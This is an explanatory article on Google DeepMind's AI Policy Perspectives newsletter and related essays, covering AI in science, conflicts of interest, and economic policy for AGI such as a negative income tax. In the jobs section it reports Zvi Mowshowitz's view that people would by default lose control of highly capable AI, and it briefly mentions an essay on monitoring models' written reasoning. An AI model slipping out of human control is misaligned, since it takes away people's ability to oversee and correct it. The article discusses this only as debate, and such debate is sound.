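# AI Policy Perspectives and the policy essays of Google DeepMind

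## What is AI Policy Perspectives, and whom does it speak for?

AI Policy Perspectives is a free Substack newsletter about AI policy and governance that dates from about 2023. Members of the policy team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, organise it. The contributors write "in a personal capacity", so each piece gives its author's view, not the employer's. Some of them also write for the public policy page of Google DeepMind's website, or for the DeepMind Institute, an essay site that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind opened in September 2026. The same idea can therefore appear in a personal newsletter and on a company website, and it is not obvious how far any of it represents Google's view.

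Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its best-known scientific work is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The lab also builds the Gemini models behind many Google products. Jennifer Beroshi, its head of policy strategy and development, told this history in a podcast interview, Analysys Mason's *Google DeepMind’s vision* (2024). She said the founders were aiming at AGI when almost nobody else took the idea seriously.

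### AGI, frontier models and agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, even among people at the lab. Beroshi defined it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically productive tasks". According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the Institute's launch essay sets a stricter test, requiring a system to show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A system could do most office work well and still fail that test because it can't do some simple task that people manage without thinking.

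The difference matters whenever someone writes that AGI is near. The launch essay concedes that current systems fail at some basic tasks and expects those gaps to close soon. Legg, who co-wrote the essay, told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) questions whether AGI has to be a single system and suggests that it may arrive as societies of AI agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

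An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes a goal and a set of tools, then plans and carries out the steps itself. In 2024 Beroshi still spoke of agents mostly as something to come. She expected chatbots to call on specialised systems, such as a protein predictor, and to act on people's behalf, and she thought people would therefore need enough oversight of those actions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which she was then using to search the EU's AI Act, would no longer qualify.

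### The newsletter

Reletter, a directory of newsletters, listed 88 issues of *AI Policy Perspectives* in June 2026, three years after the newsletter was founded, and described it as weekly. Eighty-eight issues in three years is an average of one every twelve or thirteen days, so it probably became weekly later. The issues from May and early June 2026 came out about a week apart. If that pace held, the hundredth issue appeared around the end of the summer.

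The entry lists seven regular authors and how they describe themselves. Conor Griffin does AI policy research at Google DeepMind, Don Wallace works there on policy development and strategy, and Tom Rachman is its AI policy writer. Julian Jacobs is a researcher at the lab and a doctoral student at Oxford. Séb Krier gives his post as "in house jester at DeepMind". Theo Brown lists interests (fusion, AI, human flourishing) instead of a job, and Julia Haas gives no description.

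Their pieces vary a good deal in length and seriousness. The long essays make a policy case. "Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes", by Griffin, Wallace and Brown, from spring 2026, starts from the decades of work at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in Oxfordshire. They also publish interviews, such as "AI for Criminals", from the second half of May 2026, in which Ardi Janjeva discusses how criminals take up new technology. A monthly round-up covers four papers on AI safety and responsibility. The fifth edition, in late May 2026, covered a project to test agents on "messy" real-world tasks and the risks of one of the Kimi models made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Other pieces are topical, such as "The World Cup & AI", published in early June 2026, a week before the tournament.

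The newsletter's description of itself has changed. In April 2025, its entry in the directory Sidestack included the line "Organised by members of Google DeepMind's policy team in a personal capacity". By June 2026, its entry in another directory, Reletter, described contributions from "a range of thinkers", also in a personal capacity, and did not mention the policy team. An undated version names the team as organisers and also mentions a range of contributors. The description probably changed between April 2025 and June 2026, though these dates are approximate because directories can take time to update their copies.

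The line may have changed simply because the newsletter had come to include more outside writers. But the new version is less useful to a stranger, who has to look at the authors' profiles to find the employer that the old one named.

### The newsletter, the policy page and the Institute

Google DeepMind publishes essays under its own name on its site's public policy page. One of them, *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), makes a case to governments for AI in science.

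The DeepMind Institute opened on 16 September 2026. Its directors are Legg, the lab's chief AGI scientist, who is also the institute's managing editor; Hassabis, who chairs the lab and is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet; and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Curi (2026) described the institute in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* as a forum where researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere discuss AGI's effects on society in terms the public can follow.

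The first essays ranged widely. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote about monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out, and Stephen Cave wrote about what a modest utopianism might look like. Jacobs and Alex Imas reviewed eleven policies in "Economic policy for AGI". Hassabis republished a framework for testing frontier models that he had first posted on X. That autumn the site's menu listed eight pieces, including the introduction.

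| Outlet | Who publishes it | Disclaimer | What a claim there shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newsletter | Members of Google DeepMind's policy team, on Substack | "all in a personal capacity" (Reletter) | What one author thinks |
| Public policy page | Google DeepMind, on its own website | On the science essay: views and mistakes "belong solely to the authors" (Griffin and colleagues) | What the lab is willing to put its name beside |
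| DeepMind Institute | Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, under three senior directors | "should not be read as Google's official view" (DeepMind Institute) | What the author thinks; for essays by the directors, what the leadership is considering |

A real company position looks different from all of these. In *AI and the future of scientific leadership*, Walker and Manyika announced a set of science policies as "our new Policy Framework". Kent Walker is Google's president of global affairs, the part of the company that deals with governments, and the announcement's opening doesn't distinguish the framework from Google's own view. The document itself, Google's *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI*, links to the 2024 essay on the public policy page. The link shows that the framework's writers knew of the essay, though not that Google adopts every proposal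 in it. A proposal that appears in both documents can fairly count as Google's.

Of the three, the public policy page is the hardest to attribute. Griffin and colleagues say the essay gives only their own views, yet they write of "our AlphaFold 2 system" and "our CEO", and the essay is on the lab's website. Outsiders understandably treat it as the lab's, perhaps correctly. *Seizing the AI Opportunity for Science by Google DeepMind*, BuzzRobot's notice for an online talk by Griffin, called it "Google DeepMind's recent essay".

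The authors also use the same ideas in different outlets. The 2024 essay proposed "data stocktakes", in which expert teams map what data a scientific field has and lacks. Griffin and Wallace returned to the idea in the newsletter in 2026, and its appearance on Substack is no reason to give it less weight.

At the Institute, the authors' seniority makes the disclaimer harder to believe. Its home page offers thinking on AGI "from the lab that pioneered the field", and Manyika signs company policy on Google's blog and personal essays here. When Hassabis sets out how governments might test frontier models, an official will reasonably take it as a sign of what the lab would accept. The disclaimer is easier to believe for the other contributors. Hassabis, Manyika and Legg warned in their introduction that contributors "will not always agree", and within about a week Bratton and colleagues had published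 an account of AGI quite different from the launch essay's human-brain standard.

### What a policy team does

Companies keep policy teams to decide what they want from governments and to argue for it. In 2024, Beroshi told Analysys Mason that her team focused on "driving our policy positions and building a good evidence base" for the lab's advocacy. Policy teams do research because advocacy without evidence persuades few officials.

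In 2024 Google DeepMind advertised for a policy researcher whose analysis would support "internal decision making and external engagement", so the same study may inform both the lab's own decisions and its meetings with outsiders. The lab has also advertised for someone to manage its executives' dealings with policymakers, which involved drafting talking points, developing "tailored narratives and messaging" and keeping up contacts in government and think tanks. Impact CEE's biography of Nicklas Lundblad, the lab's public policy director, described his task as "building a mandate" for the lab's mission.

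The team's place in the organisation fits that description. One executive oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a profile of the lab's vice-president for frontier AI global affairs. The agenda also mixes promotion with restraint. In *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Owen Larter, the lab's head of frontier policy and public affairs, discussed the lab's approach to governance, including both international coordination and the difficulty of getting more people to adopt AI (Frazier and Larter, 2026).

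Beroshi's recommendations give an idea of what such a team argues for. She wanted governments to promote good uses of AI and to make clear that existing law already covers most of the harm people do with it. She said developers might have to test their most powerful models, but warned against setting detailed requirements while the science of safety was young. She also asked that people judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning what it lets someone do that they could not already do with, for instance, a search engine.

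Most of this would suit Google, because it would keep new duties few and give companies a large part in writing them. But the testing requirement would apply to Google too, and she did not push a position on the contested question of publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall them. When asked, she said that she did not know where the danger of such releases would start to outweigh the benefit, and that the lab could not set that threshold alone.

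### The conflict of interest

The obvious objection to the newsletter is that its writers work for a company with a great deal to gain from their conclusions. Google sells AI and wants light, predictable rules for it. People whose jobs include building evidence for Google's advocacy also write essays on what governments should do about AI. Writing "in a personal capacity" makes clear who is responsible for the essays, but Google still pays the writers.

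This can happen through the choice of subjects, without anyone writing something false. It is fair for a round-up to examine the risks of a Chinese competitor's model, and there may be no hidden motive for choosing that subject, but readers never see the subjects an author decided against. Employees also have an ordinary reason to go easy on their own lab, whether or not anyone asks them to.

Events in 2026 gave some support to this worry. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an account by a campaign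 group, raised the same fears and added that the team might lose access. Both reports are about the responsibility team, not the newsletter, and neither describes anyone suppressing a finding. Still, some people at Google evidently thought that moving a team closer to the lobbyists could change what it is able to say.

Griffin and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem, writing that their essay "naturally reflects our vantage point as a private sector lab", but added that they believed the case held for science as a whole. The admission is welcome, but it is too general for a reader to know which of the arguments to distrust.

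Readers can do some of that sorting themselves. The authors' account of how the lab's scientists choose problems draws on more than two dozen interviews with experts inside and outside the lab, and few outsiders could have written it. Their admission that some early scientific uses of AI had "questionable impact" deserves extra weight because it goes against their employer's interest. They also claim that AI can turn out to be a net benefit in each area of risk they examine. One would expect a seller of AI to say this whether or not it was true, so the claim needs support from people who don't sell AI.

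Even careful authors can make mistakes in the expected direction. In May 2025 they removed from the essay a reference to a study of AI in materials science that had since lost all credibility. They added a note saying that they had missed the warning signs and that the mistake was a reminder to be sceptical of big claims.

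## What does it argue about AI in science?

The essay that needed that correction, *A new golden age of discovery*, starts from a worry that science now yields little for the number of people doing it. Griffin and colleagues point out that the American scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, while productivity growth has slowed in much of the world. Each breakthrough seems to need more researchers than the last. They blame scale and complexity, because scientists have more literature to master before they can add to it, and experiments are harder to run. Machine learning is good at finding patterns in large, complex data, so they conclude that it suits the problem.

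The diagnosis is the weakest step in the argument. Productivity growth depends on much besides science, and the essay later gives another reason for slow progress, that pressure to publish pushes researchers towards safe, crowded topics. If that is the main cause, a tool that speeds up everyone's work could just lead to more safe papers.

The authors see five opportunities for AI, each matched to something that slows scientists down.

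| Opportunity | What slows scientists down | An example from Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Too much to read | Gemini extracted data from the relevant part of a set of 200,000 papers within a day |
| Data | Most of the natural world lacks good data | AI predicted what proteins do, adding entries to public databases |
| Experiments | Costly, slow or scarce facilities | AlphaMissense classified 89% of 71 million possible genetic variants as likely harmful or benign |
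| Models | Equations miss part of how complex systems behave | A 2023 model forecast the weather up to ten days ahead, faster and more accurately than traditional ones |
| Solutions | Too many candidates to try | Designers of small-molecule drugs face more than 10⁶⁰ options |

Protein structures are the argument's strongest example. The traditional way to find a protein's shape is to crystallise it and fire X-rays at it, which can take years and costs about $100,000. The AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. Finding that many by experiment would have cost $20 trillion, which nobody would have paid. The database is a real gain, but it didn't save that much money, because its structures are predictions rather than measurements and laboratories would never have studied most of those proteins.

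AlphaFold also depended on laboratory work. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds more than 230,000 structures, according to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025). At $100,000 each, the experiments behind them cost about $23 billion, though some came after AlphaFold.

Griffin and colleagues turn their interviews into a "production function", the economists' term for how inputs become output. Its nine ingredients are problem selection, evaluations, compute, data, organisational design, interdisciplinary work, adoption, partnerships, and safety and responsibility. They call it a toy model and give no equation, so in practice it is a checklist. The advice on each ingredient is more useful. A good problem for AI has a vast number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear way to score an answer. The score can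 still be misleading. The lab's weather team learned that a model could score well by forecasting rain vaguely over a wide area, because the usual measures penalise a sharp forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place. The team then used more than 1,300 measures and also checked whether the model could predict cyclone tracks.

"A new golden age of discovery" weighs five risks of using AI in science: to creativity, reliability, understanding, equity and the environment. It makes much the same argument about each, that the area already has serious problems and AI could relieve some of them. Scientists in a *Nature* survey ranked the loss of understanding as the biggest risk, since a model may predict how a protein folds without showing why. The essay responds that predictions open up new questions. AlphaFold let biologists search for proteins by shape, and one group found an ancient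 relative of a protein family that may help to edit RNA. This example shows that prediction can lead to understanding, but not how often it does. The essay presents good outcomes as harder to achieve for equity and creativity.

They ask governments for a public call, backed by a global fund, for the "Hilbert problems" of AI in science, named after the 23 problems that David Hilbert published for mathematicians in 1900. They also want international observatories to map scientific data, introductory AI courses open to every postgraduate science student, and quick research into who uses AI well in science and how. In 2024 they wrote that no country had a comprehensive strategy. The UK government has since published one, the *AI for Science Strategy*, which directs up to £137 million and counts nuclear fusion among its five priority areas.

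### The data stocktake

Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) also chose fusion, the attempt to generate power by forcing light atomic nuclei together, to first try out their idea for mapping data. For *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, they interviewed 25 experts about what AI could do for the field, what was wrong with the data, and which projects would help most. They wanted projects that a government, company or philanthropist could fund and carry out within one to two years.

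Fusion research has produced a lot of data that AI developers can't use. The Joint European Torus (JET) ran for 40 years, but most of its data is raw and unvalidated, and the notes that would explain an odd reading are in scientists' logbooks. One expert called the data a "stranded asset". Releasing it may require agreement from Euratom, which funded the machine; EUROfusion, which managed the science; and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which managed operations. Newer British machines have a similar problem. MAST's funder has strong rules on open data, but the government department that funds its successor does not have the same rules.

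The essay proposes eight projects for funders. One would release at least 30% of JET's experimental data by 2028. Another would employ at least five data engineers over two years to extend MAST's open archive to the successor machine. A competition would test which AI models can predict disruptions, the plasma failures that end experiments and damage reactors. In perhaps the most original project, experts would correct an AI agent as it tried to run a difficult simulation code, so that their unwritten knowledge would be recorded in text files.

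An official could act on this proposal sooner than on any of the other science proposals. They would first have to find out the cost, because the essay gives no budgets, and choose between experts who disagreed, for instance on whether old data such as JET's is worth rescuing. Google DeepMind has an interest in the stocktake because it covers magnetic confinement, which the lab's own fusion team works on, as the authors say. UKAEA welcomed the stocktake as "a more structured approach" and said that opening up the data would take collaboration across the field.

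### From cheap ideas to slow tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) turns from data to agents. It names no authors, but says that some of them worked on the fusion stocktake. It gives three reasons why agents have become useful to scientists. First, the underlying models are better. Second, "scaffolding", the code around a model, gives it memory and tools. Third, scientists can now write "skills", often plain text files containing instructions for how their laboratory does a task.

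Two of the lab's agents show what this makes possible. Co-Scientist directs sub-agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. AlphaEvolve takes a problem written as code, with a way to score answers, then generates many candidate programs, keeps the best and bases the next round on them. It has helped to design Google's chips and helped the mathematician Terence Tao to solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

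Karl Popper described science as conjectures and refutations, and the authors argue that agents have made conjectures quick to produce while refutations are as slow as before, so validation becomes the bottleneck. Cells take time to grow, and somebody still has to make and measure a promising catalyst. Automated laboratories suit only some fields and cost a lot to build. Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

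The lab's materials research is a good example, although the authors don't use it. In 2024 Griffin and colleagues reported that GNoME, an AI system for finding new materials, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and that simulations suggested 380,000 of them were stable. According to Channing and Ghosh, outside researchers had made 736 of the crystals, about one for every 500 stable candidates. Even crystals that have been made may not be new. New Scientist's article *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reported that the company had announced about 40 new materials made with GNoME's help in 2023, and that Robert Palgrave of University College London later found that none were new.

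Others outside Google DeepMind make the same argument. Imperial College London's *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* also describes the bottleneck in science moving from producing ideas to verifying them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper, cites the growing number of submissions to machine-learning conferences as a sign that checking already lags behind. It adds that peer review assumes a human author whom others can question and punish, which they can't do with an AI agent.

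*Conjecture Machines* mentions only briefly that most scientists already have plenty of ideas and struggle to know which to pursue. Agents will therefore worsen the laboratory bottleneck if they only add ideas, but ease it if they choose better ones, because fewer experiments will fail. They should be judged by how many of their top choices hold up when tested, and by whether a good scientist would have done as well.

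### How often are the agents right?

*Conjecture Machines* opens with José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade studying how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria. These elements are parasites of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They can carry genes for antibiotic resistance and occur in more than 200 bacterial species, according to O'Hare, in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. They build their own shells but lack the tail that a phage uses to inject its DNA into a cell. The team discovered that the elements take tails from different kinds of phage, which lets them enter different bacteria.

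Before the team published this, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, listing the team's own first. He was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

But Co-Scientist had been given much of the answer. New Scientist reported that its material included a 2023 paper by the same team, which already described the elements stealing phage tails. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. When the paper was written, the team believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later learned that they could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the team back.

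The result is still impressive. Penadés, who had no funding from Google, said that the other AI systems his team tried all failed, some even when they had the paper with the answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) also reports that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research. Co-Scientist joined up published facts better than the experts had. *Conjecture Machines* leaves out the 2023 paper, so its readers will probably imagine something closer to a discovery from nothing. It also claims that the insight would have saved the team years if Penadés could have taken it back in time. That may be true, but a Co-Scientist running before 2023 could not have read the paper, and the team would still have had to do the experiments, which the essay itself argues are the slow part.

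The liver test is closer to a direct comparison between a scientist and the AI. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three, and he tested all five on human liver cells. Neither of his drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and also helped liver cells regenerate.

With only five drugs, chance could easily produce this result. If two of the five worked and were determined at random, both would be on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that all the drugs Co-Scientist identified were already well established as antifibrotic. Peltz replied that there had been more evidence for the two he chose himself. Google paid a small amount towards the tests. The abstract of *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing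 for Human Liver Fibrosis* covers 14 drugs and describes five as antifibrotic, so at least three of the effective drugs did not come from Co-Scientist.

The best-known number from the test is 91%. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in May that the cancer drug vorinostat had blocked that share of a damage response that can drive scarring. In the abstract, the figure refers to changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA, in lab-grown liver tissue, not to a reduction in scarring in patients.

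The mathematical evidence is stronger. Aletheia, another of the lab's agents, pairs a program that writes proofs with one that checks them for flaws and returns them for revision. In February 2026 it entered First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research problems that mathematicians had kept unpublished so that no model could have been trained on them. It solved six within the week allowed, the best result of any entrant. The organisers fixed the number of attempts in advance, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

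Outside tests are harder to find in the laboratory sciences. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three claims in radiation biology made by KOSMOS, an AI scientist from another developer. One held up, one failed and one was ambiguous. Even combined with the tests of Co-Scientist's drugs, where two out of three succeeded, these are far too few attempts to guide a funding policy.

All ten people interviewed for *Conjecture Machines* work at Google DeepMind, and some are describing their own products. Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead Co-Scientist, is frank that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. But the paper includes no outside critic, even though O'Reilly's objection had been in print for more than a year. *Conjecture Machines* does call for independent evaluation, which may be difficult to get. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London said in Horizons'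 *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* that the superbug study took so many resources that scientists would need to work with Google to repeat it. Co-Scientist has at least been through a journal's review. According to Nature Asia (2026), *Nature* published a paper on the system in May 2026 and ran an editorial headed "Why AI cannot do good science without humans".

### Are the main barriers social?

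Channing and Ghosh, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, doubt that smarter agents are what science needs most. They argue that the main constraints are often social and institutional. Scientists get little credit for preparing data, disciplines use incompatible formats, and many researchers can't get enough computing power. In one cancer project, people spent 329.5 hours reconciling nine files and found only 41 data fields that appeared in three or more of them. Channing and Ghosh also object to talk of "AI scientists", because current systems mostly search and summarise literature and do not decide which questions are worth asking. First Proof makes the claim about searching and summarising look dated, but the claim about choosing questions still fits the evidence, since Penadés and Peltz both brought their own.

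Channing and Ghosh give much of the credit for AlphaFold to CASP, a competition that has tested protein predictions against unreleased experimental results since 1994. Without it, they say, DeepMind would have struggled to show progress. The 2024 essay also praises CASP and calls for better incentives to curate data, so the two sides agree on more than Channing and Ghosh's talk of myths suggests. The fusion stocktake may even be the best evidence for Channing and Ghosh's argument, because ownership disputes, long embargoes and a shortage of engineers keep fusion data out of use, and a better model would not solve any of these problems.

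The disagreement is about what to pay for first. *Conjecture Machines* gives funders four priorities: access to agents for all scientists, public data that agents can use, more laboratory capacity for testing, and agents to help peer reviewers. Access is an odd first priority if testing is the bottleneck, and Google sells that access. The paper also gives a better reason for it, which is that scientists need to use the tools to evaluate them.

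Their argument leads most directly to spending on laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated facilities, and Google DeepMind pays for some outside scientists to test ideas from agents. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes peer review pilots with three leading conferences. Agents could catch errors that tired reviewers miss, but an author and reviewer who rely on the same model may share its mistakes.

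### What changed between the essays

In November 2024 Griffin and colleagues thought that AI assistants made "a relatively small contribution to a relatively narrow range of tasks". They wrote that AI could plausibly help with hypotheses in the near term, but would need further breakthroughs to match the deeper creativity of human scientists. Penadés tried Co-Scientist that year. By July 2026 Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at the lab, expected scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents had done overnight. The earlier essay was too cautious about AI's ability to generate ideas, but it was right that laboratory work would be harder to automate.

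It was also more optimistic about careers, predicting that demand for scientists would grow as AI made science cheaper. *Conjecture Machines* predicts that junior scientists will worry about institutions spending money on AI instead of staff. It suggests that students may need periods of work without agents to develop the judgement to use them.

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. The 2024 essay's best mathematical example was a pair of systems that solved four of six problems from an Olympiad for school pupils. By February 2026, the AI system Aletheia was solving research problems in First Proof.

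Thang Luong, who led the Aletheia project, predicted that even mathematics would suffer "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than humans can review them. Alex Davies, who also leads work on mathematics at Google DeepMind, said he could imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Luong also hopes that mathematics will give other sciences tools for checking their ideas. Those ideas will be harder to check than proofs. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but finding out whether vorinostat helps people with liver fibrosis requires a clinical trial.

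## What does it argue about jobs and economic policy?

Slow steps such as clinical trials are one reason to expect people to keep working alongside AI for some time. Séb Krier, a regular author of the newsletter, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in his essay "The Cyborg Era". His title refers to a period, now beginning, in which people and AI both contribute to many kinds of work.

Krier is optimistic even though he expects AI to become very capable. He thinks its progress will be uneven, with no sudden moment when a single agent can do everything a person does. He also thinks forecasters focus too much on digital tasks and too little on robots and physical bottlenecks. Businesses need products that suit local needs and laws, and they have to reorganise before they get much value from them. He compares AI's spread with trade and immigration, which also brought new pools of intelligence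 into economies, always gradually and unevenly.

He also relies on comparative advantage, the idea that someone who is worse at everything can still be worth employing. Suppose an hour of an AI's computing time produces $500 of drug design or $50 of bookkeeping, while an hour of a bookkeeper's time produces $1 of drug design or $25 of bookkeeping. The AI is better at both, but it gives up $500 of drug design for every hour it spends on bookkeeping. So while computing time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the bookkeeping to the bookkeeper.

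This keeps the bookkeeper in work but doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If computing became so plentiful that an hour cost $2, the AI could do the bookkeeper's hourly output for $1, and nobody would pay the bookkeeper more than that. Krier accepts that the period will end. He thinks four conditions would have to hold first: AI is so superior that people get in its way, computing is abundant, no bottlenecks remain, and there is no demand for anything human. But jobs could become scarce or badly paid long before all four held.

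### Who benefits once AI does the work?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, called Krier's essay unusually good and agreed with much of it, but he expects a rougher transition, in which people have to change jobs repeatedly and unemployment rises steadily in the second half of the period. Krier points out that people always find new things to want. Mowshowitz replies that a new want creates jobs only if people are still useful in meeting it. He adds that work whose value comes from a human doing it is unlikely to employ everyone.

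Krier imagines a later economy in which AI systems do all the production and would rather people kept out of it, but still make what people ask for, such as a new underwater theme park. Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that Krier assumes, without arguing for it, that people would remain the beneficiaries. He thinks that by default people would lose control of sufficiently capable AI and quite likely all die, so anyone who predicts that humanity will live comfortably off AI's work should explain how people stay in charge.

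Krier did clarify for him that the "long time" he expects the period to last means about 10 to 20 years. That makes the forecast less reassuring than it sounds, since someone who is 30 now would be 40 to 50 when the period ends. The clarification doesn't answer the objection about control.

Even if AI stayed perfectly obedient, people as a group could benefit while many individuals did not. Someone with no wage and no shares couldn't buy even groceries. Krier's colleagues have looked at this problem more directly.

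### Choosing a policy without knowing the future

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper listed among Google DeepMind's publications, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures against a range of futures, from mild disruption to a theoretical economy that no longer needs human labour. Jacobs and Imas (2026) cover only 11 policies in an essay of the same title for a wider audience. They published it with the DeepMind Institute, whose pieces are not Google's official view. Julian Jacobs also writes for the newsletter, and Alex Imas directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind.

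Jacobs and Imas evaluate policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility and implementation. These criteria can easily conflict. Giving every citizen a large stake in the AI industry might give people much more agency but be almost impossible to legislate. A training scheme is easy to start but would be of little use in a scenario where there are no jobs to train for.

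The research paper makes its comparisons with an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology". In a typical system of this kind, several AI agents each judge an option, often from different points of view or against different criteria, and a rule combines their judgements into an overall result. Such systems are useful for large comparisons. Judging 24 measures against four criteria in each of five scenarios, for example, would require 480 separate judgements, more than most panels of economists would be willing to make.

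The paper recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy. In decision theory, a policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. One common rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Policy | Score if disruption is mild | Score if it is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
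| Retraining | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Public fund that owns shares in AI companies | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The negative income tax is not the best choice in either future, but it scores close to the best in both. Retraining does well if disruption is mild and fails badly if it is severe. With these scores, retraining still has the higher expected value unless the chance of severe disruption is above 25%. A least-regret rule ignores such probabilities, which is useful when nobody knows them, but it also gives an improbable disaster as much weight as a likely one.

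The strategy in *Economic Policy for AGI* is based on a negative income tax, alongside targeted industrial policy (government support for chosen industries).

### How a negative income tax works

A negative income tax pays people with low earnings and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. The free-market economist Milton Friedman made the idea famous in the 1960s. Someone with no earnings receives the full payment, called the guarantee, and the taper is the share of each extra dollar earned that is subtracted from it. For example, if the guarantee is $12,000 and the taper is 50%, someone earning $10,000 receives $12,000 minus $5,000, or $7,000.

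| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

Working always leaves people better off in this example, though they keep only half of each extra dollar they earn, and less if they also pay other taxes on it. Payments end when earnings reach the guarantee divided by the taper, which is $24,000 here. Raising the guarantee to $18,000 would move that cutoff to $36,000 and make many more people eligible. A government could keep the cutoff at $24,000 by raising the taper to 75%, but people would then keep only a quarter of each extra dollar.

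The argument for the tax as a hedge rests on the same arithmetic. If AI barely affects jobs, few people qualify and the scheme stays small, but if earnings fall, payments rise automatically. Nobody has to prove that AI was responsible or pass a new law during a crisis. If nobody earned anything, everyone without other income would get the full $12,000, and the scheme would in effect be a basic income. A government could therefore keep the same programme as the economy changed.

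It gives less help to professionals whom AI may displace. Someone whose salary fell from $90,000 to $40,000 would get nothing in this example. Wage insurance, which pays workers part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, would suit that person better. If it covered half the loss, it would pay $25,000. A scheme that leaves out most of the middle class may also struggle to win their votes.

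### Can language models rank policies?

A ranking by language models is weak evidence that one economic policy is better than another. The models learned about policies from what people have written, so a well-known proposal with distinguished supporters may score well because of its reputation. No one can compare the scores with results either, because no country has had an economy without human labour.

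Adding agents has a limited benefit, because averaging judgments cancels out only the errors that the judges don't share. Agents running on the same model probably share many errors, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than it appears. For example, if each agent's error has a typical size of 1 and any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten agents would still have an error of 0.8, against about 0.3 for ten independent judges. A thousand agents would only bring it down to 0.77.

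The choice of weights also matters, because a small change in them may reorder the list. Choosing them means deciding how much agency a society should give up for welfare, which is a political question that modeling can't resolve.

Researchers have also used language models on economic policy in ways that are easier to test. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes a tax planner built on a language model and evaluates it in a simulated economy. The simulation may be unrealistic, but researchers can measure the effects of the planner's taxes in it. A reasonable minimum test for a ranking by agents would be to repeat it with models from several developers, vary the weights, and compare the result with the judgement of human economists who disagree with each other.

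Agents could still help find objections that a small team had missed, or show which conclusions change with the assumptions. The case for a negative income tax doesn't depend on their support, since any reader can check with a calculator that its payments rise automatically as earnings fall. The US government ran large trials of the tax between 1968 and 1982, in which recipients worked somewhat less. These trials are better evidence about how people respond than any number of agents, although they took place in an economy with plenty of jobs.

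### Who would pay?

The paper's abstract doesn't estimate the strategy's cost or name a tax to fund it, although tax measures are among the 24. A $12,000 guarantee would cost $120 billion a year for every ten million people without earnings. Those people would also stop paying tax on wages, so a main source of funding would shrink as the cost grew. In a severe case, the money would have to come largely from profits, capital or consumption.

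Other writers are more specific. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested funding a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). He also wants wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. Google would presumably be one of these companies, so there is good reason to ask its researchers which taxes they would choose.

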